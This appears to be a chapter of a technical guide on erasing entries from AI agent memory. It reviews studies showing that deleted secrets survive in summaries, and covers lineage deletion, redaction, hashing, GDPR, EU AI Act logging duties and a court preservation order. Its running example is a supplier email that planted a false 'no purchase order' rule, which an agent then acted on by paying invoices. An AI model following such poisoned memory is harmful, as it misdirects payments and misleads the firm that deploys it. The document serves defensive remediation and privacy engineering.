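To know whether a deleted entry still matters in later sessions, an auditor needs something to compare the agent with. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, gave each test agent a twin. One agent received an invented code, built a summary of its memory and then had the original record deleted. Its twin went through the same steps with a neutral message in place of the code. The researchers calculated the difference between the two recovery rates:

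$$\Delta = \text{recovery after exposure and deletion} - \text{recovery without exposure}$$

If both agents give the right code, they may have guessed it or drawn on general knowledge. If only the exposed agent does, the code must have survived the deletion.

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and two sets of 200 pairs. The second set used kinds of code, wording and vocabulary that the researchers had held back during development. Asking once "What is my …?", with the name of the code filled in, recovered the deleted code in 68% of cases in the first set and 64% in the second, while the twins never produced it.

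These averages combine very different cases.

| How the original records held the code | Recovered, first set | Recovered, second set |
|---|---|---|
| One record stated it | 48 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Several records restated it | 38 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Related clues accompanied it | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Separate records held its parts | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The surviving copy was in the summary. When Saleh and colleagues used a store that kept only separate records and no summary, they could not recover the deleted information by asking the question.

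Scattered pieces can still reveal a secret, despite the zeros in the last row. In another experiment, the researchers stored the three parts of a code in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. The memory held no complete copy. One question recovered the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases across Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3. When the researchers left out the number at the end, no model could give the full code, but the models still revealed the remaining parts in most cases.

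A false rule can also survive split across several entries. One entry might describe Delta Parts as a "fast-track supplier", and another might say that fast-track suppliers need no purchase order. A search for the original sentence would find neither entry, although together they imply the same rule.

Lineage deletion removes an entry and every derived entry recorded as built from it, then rebuilds the derived entries that had other sources. In AfterDeleteBench, it reduced recovery of the code to zero, including recovery of its separate parts. The researchers had recorded the complete lineage, and the procedure removed the only place where the code survived, so the result confirms that the procedure works when every link is known.

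Saleh and colleagues also tested a filter that stopped the agent from saving a deleted code again. The filter kept a protected fingerprint of the code and compared each new entry with it. It blocked every attempt to save the code again, but under a longer set of questions the agent still revealed the code in about 74% of cases, exactly as often as without the filter. The filter also required an exact match, so a code with different capitalization would have got past it, and a reworded purchasing rule certainly would.

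Stopping a model from saving its answers can still be worthwhile. In cases where Qwen had revealed the code, letting it save its answer increased how many new sessions repeated the code, from 64 to 76 of 76 in one set and from 58 to 69 of 75 in the other. With Mistral and Phi-3, the effect was small, sometimes an increase and sometimes a decrease.

### When the scoring program missed the secret

At first, Mistral and Phi-3 appeared to reveal nothing. Each model was supposed to put its answer inside an object called `final_prediction`, but the scoring program looked for it one level higher, so a model that followed the instructions could give the correct code and score zero.

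The researchers hadn't kept the original replies, so they couldn't tell what those models had revealed. They repeated the comparison with new cases and saved everything. Under the old instructions, the official score was again zero, but the code appeared in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's. After they corrected the instructions, the official score rose to 72% for Mistral and 75% for Phi-3.

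The same fault distorted the comparison of results with and without the write filter. In the original first set, new sessions appeared to produce the code in 51% of cases without the filter and 68% with it, as if blocking a write had made the leak worse. In a later run with saved replies, the program counted 55 disclosures without the filter and 72 with it, although all 76 replies in each condition contained the code.

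An operator who tests a deletion should record a pass or fail, but also keep the agent's complete replies and search them for the deleted text. The same test should be run on an agent that still has the entry. If that agent scores zero, the scoring is probably broken. A control agent that never had the entry can't reveal this, because it should score zero anyway.

### How much a real store would retain

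AfterDeleteBench is strong evidence that deleting a source can leave its content usable, but its percentages don't predict how often this happens in a commercial product. The secrets were short invented codes, and the models were small and already old by October 2026. The summary was the records joined word for word, whereas a real summary might have dropped or reworded the code. The model also received the whole memory at once. There was no control group of agents that kept the record, so the results don't show what share of ordinary recall survived deletion.

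*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) used memory that models had actually written. A model with 1.5 billion parameters copied the exact secret into a derived entry in 14 of 35 cases and kept at least its topic in 22. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers made each original message unreadable, searched every file as an attacker would, and still recovered 67 of 71 secrets. That count may include some cases where only the topic survived, but it suggests that a model that is better at writing memory entries also preserves more of what an operator wants to remove.

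After ordinary deletion the figure was 70 of 71, because storage software leaves remnants too. A database may keep a deleted row in space it hasn't reused, a search index may keep the numerical version of the text, and a backup made before the deletion still contains the entry. Ameur and colleagues also read the code of mem0, a widely used memory program, and found that version 2.2.1 writes the old text of a deleted entry into a history table. These remnants rarely reach the agent by themselves, but they matter if somebody steals the disk or restores a backup, which would bring back the Delta Parts rule.

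Derived entries also persist in complete memory systems. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems, including Mem0 and Zep, by deleting or correcting sources, or changing the tools that stored procedures relied on. Between 70% and 94% of the affected entries remained available to the agent.

### Consumer assistants two days after deletion

Jarin and colleagues, whose tests had shown gaps in the visible memory pages, then tested deletion in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They deleted their invented users' chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each personal detail again. The table shows the share of answers that contained the correct value. The "Before" column covers answers given after the researchers had deleted the chats but not the saved memories. Replika's figure in that column is calculated from the published average.

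| Assistant | Before, questions about each detail | After, same questions | After, adversarial prompts | After, same questions, when pasted text had included "remember" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% |

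Deleting Copilot's saved memories made almost no difference in the ordinary test, possibly because its memory page was empty and there was little to delete. When the pasted text had contained memory phrases, deletion nearly eliminated correct answers. Gemini's result was 0.0%, but other prompts and the version with memory phrases still drew out some details.

The study has no control that was never exposed to the deleted information, like the twins in AfterDeleteBench. Jarin and colleagues relied on rare values to rule out guessing. This is convincing for details such as ulcerative colitis or the approval of an H-1B work visa, both of which ChatGPT revealed after deletion, but less so for relationship status or alcohol use, where a guess could easily be right. The near-zero results for Claude and Gemini suggest that the questions reveal little about the answers, but ChatGPT may guess more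 often. Asking it the same questions on a new account would have shown how often it guesses correctly. Claude's 0.6% is too small to interpret, because the model that graded the answers was wrong about 1% of the time.

The 48-hour wait may also have been too short. The researchers chose it to allow for delays that providers acknowledge, and it is twice the 24 hours that Anthropic gave for removing a deleted conversation from Claude's older summary. But OpenAI allows 30 days to remove details drawn from past chats after a user turns off the feature that uses them. As in the storage test, some of ChatGPT's correct answers may have come from material that was already due for removal.

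Gemini's results fit this explanation. The test accounts had no option to delete its memories, so the researchers could only repeat the steps for deleting chats. Correct answers to the ordinary questions still fell from 10.3% to zero, and the passage of time may have contributed to the drop. A second test after 31 days would show whether ChatGPT's figure falls in the same way.

### What lineage deletion costs

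Lineage deletion can remove much more than the operator intended. To be sure of catching every influence, Ameur and colleagues count everything the model saw while writing an entry as one of its sources. Their system, Linera, then encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the keys of those sources. When the operator destroys the key to the supplier's email, the line from session 12, the nightly summary and all encrypted backups of them become unreadable, and nobody has to find the copies first. (It can't reach text that someone copied out of the system earlier, or another email that makes the same claim.)

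If a fraction *p* of all messages is deleted at random, an entry built from *f* messages survives with a probability of about:

$$(1-p)^f$$

If the operator deletes 1% of messages, an entry built from 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one built from 100 has only a 37% chance. In the experiments with the larger model, deleting 1% of messages removed 3.8% of derived entries when each came from a window of four messages, and 73% when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries. Answers were also better with the small windows.

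The manufacturer could therefore write one summary per supplier instead of one for the whole night. Deleting the Delta Parts email would then mean losing the summary about Delta Parts, but the notes on freight and gaskets would remain.

Rebuilding recovers part of the loss. Zhao and colleagues' system withdraws all affected entries, rebuilds those it can from the remaining sources, and returns them to use only after they pass a check. After deletions, it restored 22% of the entries it considered repairable on one benchmark and 5% on the other. When the researchers supplied a corrected source as well as deleting the old one, the figures rose to 45% and 33%. An operator who removes a false purchasing rule should therefore replace it with the correct one. Both this system and AfterDeleteBench's lineage deletion had complete records of what each entry was derived from, which few operators can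 expect to have.

### Removing the Delta Parts rule

The operator can apply these findings in seven steps. The order matters because an agent or background program that is still running can copy the rule faster than a person can delete it.

1. Pause loading. Stop new sessions from starting, and stop the nightly summary and anything else that writes to the store. Take the payment tool away from sessions that are already open.

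2. Quarantine the line from session 12 and every entry recorded as derived from it, so that none of them can load. Save the list of links before deleting anything, because some stores may delete the links along with the record. Use the loading log, if there is one, to list the sessions that received the rule.

3. Delete the line where the software really keeps it. In Codex, for example, that means the database record as well as the handbook. Then delete the transcript that contains the supplier's email or, if the firm has a duty to keep it, exclude it from future consolidation. Otherwise the next nightly run could extract the rule again.

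4. Follow the lineage forwards and delete the quarantined derived entries. Search for copies that have no recorded link, using "Delta", "purchase order", "exempt" and any label such as "fast-track". Read whatever the sessions from step 2 wrote after they received the rule.

5. Rebuild the summary from the remaining sources and the finance department's actual policy. Someone should read the new text before it can load.

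6. End every session that received the rule, including chats that have been open for weeks, and start new ones. Don't resume an old conversation or paste its summary into the new session. The finance department has to deal separately with any invoice the agent has already paid.

7. Test the agent in new sessions before giving the payment tool back. Run the nightly program once, then give the agent several Delta Parts invoices without purchase orders and a dummy payment tool. Give the same invoices to one copy of the agent that never had the rule and to another that still has it, and keep all the replies. If a provider hosts the memory, repeat the test after its longest stated deletion period.

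In AfterDeleteBench, 3,081 of 3,088 successful recoveries came from the first question, so a short test can find an obvious leftover. The test is less reliable if someone has told the agent to keep quiet about the rule, so it is better to remove any such instruction first and judge the agent by whether it pays.

Backups will still contain the rule after the seventh step. The operator can keep a list of deleted entries' identifiers outside the store and, whenever someone restores a backup, delete those entries again before any session loads from it.

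## Can a store keep a full history and still erase?

After the false Delta Parts rule is gone from every session, an investigator in the finance department may still want to read exactly what session 12 wrote, because the firm paid an invoice that nobody had approved. The salesperson who sent the supplier's email may want the manufacturer to erase her name and message. A store that keeps every version lets the investigator read the entry, but it also keeps the salesperson's name and message.

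Keeping a full history conflicts most sharply with erasure in an append-only ledger, where software can add items but can't remove them. Ding and colleagues describe one such ledger for agent memory and point out that honouring a request to forget would break this basic rule. They conclude that the works they examined don't yet resolve whether history or deletion should take priority. Another design in their survey rebuilds the agent's entire state by replaying a log from the beginning. An investigator could use it to reconstruct a past session exactly, but the log keeps growing, and removing one event could change everything the software computes after it.

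Developers have found several compromises, each of which gives up part of the history or leaves something behind.

### Redacting the text and keeping the record

In Anthropic's managed store, only redaction can alter a saved version of a memory. It empties the version's text, path, size and hash but keeps the record of who made the change and when. Anthropic recommends it for leaked passwords, personal data and users' deletion requests. Emptying the path matters because a file name such as `delta-parts-no-purchase-order.md` would reveal what the memory said even without the text.

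The operator can't redact the current version of a live memory, so they first have to replace the text or delete the memory. Deletion adds a version with no text, but the version before it still holds the false sentence. The operator then has to redact that version and any earlier one that contains the sentence.

Waiting for old versions to expire is less reliable. Anthropic describes its 30-day retention period as a minimum, so a version may last longer. If the operator corrects the Delta Parts memory instead of deleting it, the false text could remain for years among the recent versions that the store always keeps. An auditor would welcome this, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who had asked for erasure.

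Redacting a version also leaves the session transcript unchanged, so it may still contain the agent's original note and the supplier's email. If the operator deletes the transcript too, the investigator can still show that the agent wrote something during session 12 on a certain date, but not what it wrote.

The record that survives redaction can itself be personal data. If an employee edited the memory through Anthropic's web console, the version keeps the employee's user identifier after the salesperson's details are redacted, and even after the employee's account is deleted.

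### Destroying the key

An operator can also encrypt entries and destroy the keys when someone asks for erasure, as in Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera. The encrypted text stays in place but nobody can read it.

Key destruction works well with a Merkle log if the log contains hashes of the encrypted text. Destroying the key doesn't change that text, so the saved root still matches and the operator can prove that nobody has altered the log. If the log contained hashes of the readable text instead, someone could use them to test guesses about what was deleted.

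The method depends on destroying every copy of the key, including any in a backup of the key store. It also needs a separate key for each entry or small group of entries, since destroying a key that covers the whole store would erase everything. Even then, when an entry was written, the length of its encrypted text and its links to other entries may remain visible.

### Why an ordinary hash can reveal a fact

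Some operators may want to keep a hash of a deleted entry so that they can later prove what it said or recognise it if it returns from a backup. But if the entry was short and predictable, someone could recover it by hashing guesses until one matches, as they could with a hashed birth date.

Suppose someone obtains the hash of the Delta Parts entry and suspects that it concerned a supplier's exemption from purchase orders. With 2,000 possible supplier names and 500 ways of wording the exemption, they have to hash and compare:

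$$2{,}000 \times 500 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ sentences}$$

An ordinary laptop can do that in seconds. A match would reveal the supplier's name and the exact wording. If the store also kept the entry's size, the search would be shorter, because the guesser could skip every sentence that wasn't 48 characters long.

Adding a random value to the text before hashing it, known as salting, prevents the guesser from using a ready-made table of hashes. It doesn't prevent guesses about one entry if the random value is stored beside the hash, as it often is. A keyed hash gives better protection:

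$$\text{tag} = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{text})$$

HMAC is a standard way to compute a tag from a text using a hash function and a secret key. An outsider without the key can't check a guess at the text against the tag. The operator still can, so the tag isn't anonymous to the operator. If the operator destroys the key, the tag no longer reveals the text, but nobody can use it to recognise the entry either. Like the write filter in AfterDeleteBench, the tag matches only exact copies.

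A deletion marker, or tombstone, can avoid this problem because it needs no information about the deleted text. It could contain only a random identifier and the date of deletion, which is enough to remove the entry again after someone restores a backup. Ding and colleagues say a store should expose these markers, among other records, so that a test program can check its deletions.

Markers can still reveal information, and Ding and colleagues cite database research that treats the pattern of deletions as a possible leak. For example, a colleague who saw a new marker in an employee's health folder the day after a medical appointment would learn something even though the note was gone. A marker also doesn't prove that every copy has been deleted. Ding and colleagues found no work in their collection that offered cryptographic proof that deleted information was absent across entries, indexes,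 summaries and later actions.

### Choosing how long to keep a history

With a fixed retention period, nobody has to decide how long to keep each entry, but the period must be longer than it takes to notice a problem. Suppose finance reviews payments every 90 days and wrong payments are spread evenly over that time. Even if the agent stored each false entry on the day of the payment, a 30-day history would cover only about a third of the cases by the review. The odds would be worse for Delta Parts, because the agent stored the rule weeks before session 40.

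A history of 120 days would cover the whole quarter and another month, but it would also keep the salesperson's details for four months. The manufacturer could keep different fields for different periods, perhaps 30 days for text taken from emails and a year for entry and session identifiers. It would then need a separate, restricted copy of any text that becomes part of an investigation.

### What the GDPR requires

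The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people. A firm that uses a memory store in its business normally has the legal duties of the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data.

Under Article 15, people can ask a firm for a copy of their data, and can ask why the firm uses it, who receives it and how long the firm plans to keep it. If the firm got the data from someone else, they can also ask for any available information about its source. Recording where each entry came from therefore helps a firm answer these requests as well as audits. The requests also cover old versions and logs that contain the person's data.

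Article 17 gives people a right to erasure without undue delay on certain grounds, for instance if the firm no longer needs the data, used it unlawfully, or relied on a consent that the person has withdrawn. The firm must normally reply within one month, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. The right doesn't apply where the firm needs the data for one of these reasons:

- freedom of expression and information
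- a legal obligation under EU or national law, or a task in the public interest
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair that work
- legal claims

Each exception covers only the data its purpose requires. If the manufacturer disputes the invoice, it may be able to keep the salesperson's email as evidence, but the dispute wouldn't justify keeping a note about her holiday plans. Article 18 also provides for restriction, under which a firm keeps the data but largely stops using it, for example while checking its accuracy. A restricted evidence file that the agent can't access would suit this purpose.

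The false rule names no person, so the GDPR usually wouldn't cover it by itself, but it does cover the email's sender and the employee identifier in the version history. The GDPR exempts a person who keeps notes for purely private or household purposes, but that exemption doesn't extend to a company that hosts the notes.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act creates an opposing duty to keep logs for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply the systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

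The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

Many memory stores will remain outside these duties even then. Agents that match invoices with purchase orders, write code or plan meals aren't normally high-risk. If the manufacturer used an agent to rank job applicants, the agent's logs would probably be covered. But a duty to log events doesn't require keeping every version of a memory, and Article 12 doesn't specify whether a log must contain the text that memory supplied.

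Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act simply overrides the other when both cover a system. The GDPR lets a firm keep data that another EU law requires it to keep, while the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise. A firm can avoid much of this conflict by logging entries' identifiers and leaving out people's details.

### Advice from data-protection authorities

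*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), distinguishes the working memory an agent uses from the logs people use to supervise it. Where either contains personal data, the AEPD expects designers to provide for access, correction, erasure, restriction and objection from the start.

AEPD treats logs as both a safeguard and a risk. They let a firm trace what an agent did, and they deter abuse. But they can also become a means of surveilling employees, or be reused for another purpose, such as adjusting a model. The risk grows when one language model serves several departments, because its log collects personal information from all of them.

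AEPD suggests a selective "no log" policy for that situation. The shared model records only the source and type of each request, while each department keeps the content in its own log under its own rules. The manufacturer could then erase a job applicant's details from the personnel log without changing the history of Delta Parts. AEPD also recommends strict retention periods for each category of data, based on what each part of the system needs.

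The question is more open in the UK. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, lists how much personal information, and what kind, is needed to govern agents as a valuable subject for research. The ICO says its January 2026 report on agentic AI isn't guidance, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

### When a court stops deletion

A court can suspend deletion even when both the user and the provider want the data deleted. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in January 2025 they asked the court to make the company preserve all its output logs. The magistrate judge refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

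On 13 May 2025, the same judge, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output log data that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Wang noted that OpenAI still hadn't told the court whether it would preserve such data without an order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that on 26 June the district judge declined to reconsider the order. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

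OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as the API unless the customer had a Zero Data Retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store prompts or answers. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. If the manufacturer had built its purchasing agent on the ordinary API, OpenAI would have had to keep the agent's outputs because of a lawsuit unrelated to the manufacturer.

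The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts linked to more than 80 web domains named by the publishers, wherever the requests came from.

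On 22 October 2025, OpenAI said it was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September. The set may begin in April because OpenAI normally takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so some April chats would still have existed when the order arrived.

OpenAI kept the data in a separate system. Only a small legal and security team could access it, and they could use the data only to meet legal obligations. A deleted chat still disappeared from the user's account immediately. If OpenAI followed these rules, the preserved copy couldn't influence a later session, but the data the user wanted erased still existed. The order concerned output logs and didn't mention saved memories.

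A provider may not offer a zero-retention agreement for an agent with hosted memory. Anthropic, for example, excludes Managed Agents from its agreement unless the customer hosts the agent's environment. An operator should therefore tell people that a legal order may delay erasure, and ask the provider which of its services such an order could apply to.

### What should remain of the Delta Parts entry

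Suppose the manufacturer uses Anthropic's managed store and is disputing the payment it made in session 40. It could divide the remaining information as follows. The periods are examples, and the manufacturer would have to check them against its own legal duties.

| Information | What the operator does with it | Who may read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false sentence | Deletes and redacts it in the store; keeps one copy in an evidence file | The investigator and the firm's lawyer | Until the dispute ends |
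| Path, size and ordinary hash | Removes them by redaction | Nobody | No longer than the text in the store |
| Session identifier, time and kind of change | Leaves them in the version history and exports a copy | People who audit the agent | At least 30 days in the store; one year in the export |
| The supplier's email | Copies it to the evidence file, then deletes the session transcript | The investigator and the firm's lawyer | Until the dispute ends |
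| The salesperson's name | Blacks it out in the evidence file unless the claim depends on it | The investigator and the firm's lawyer, if it stays | Until the dispute ends, at the latest |
| Deletion marker with a random identifier | Keeps it outside the store | Staff who restore backups | Until the last backup with the entry expires |
| Payment record | Leaves it in the accounting system | The finance department | As long as accounting law requires |

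The operator should copy the evidence before deleting anything, because redaction may not leave a recoverable original. The copy must stay out of every folder and database the agent can search. Otherwise, in session 41, the agent could find the sentence in the file the firm kept to prove it was false.
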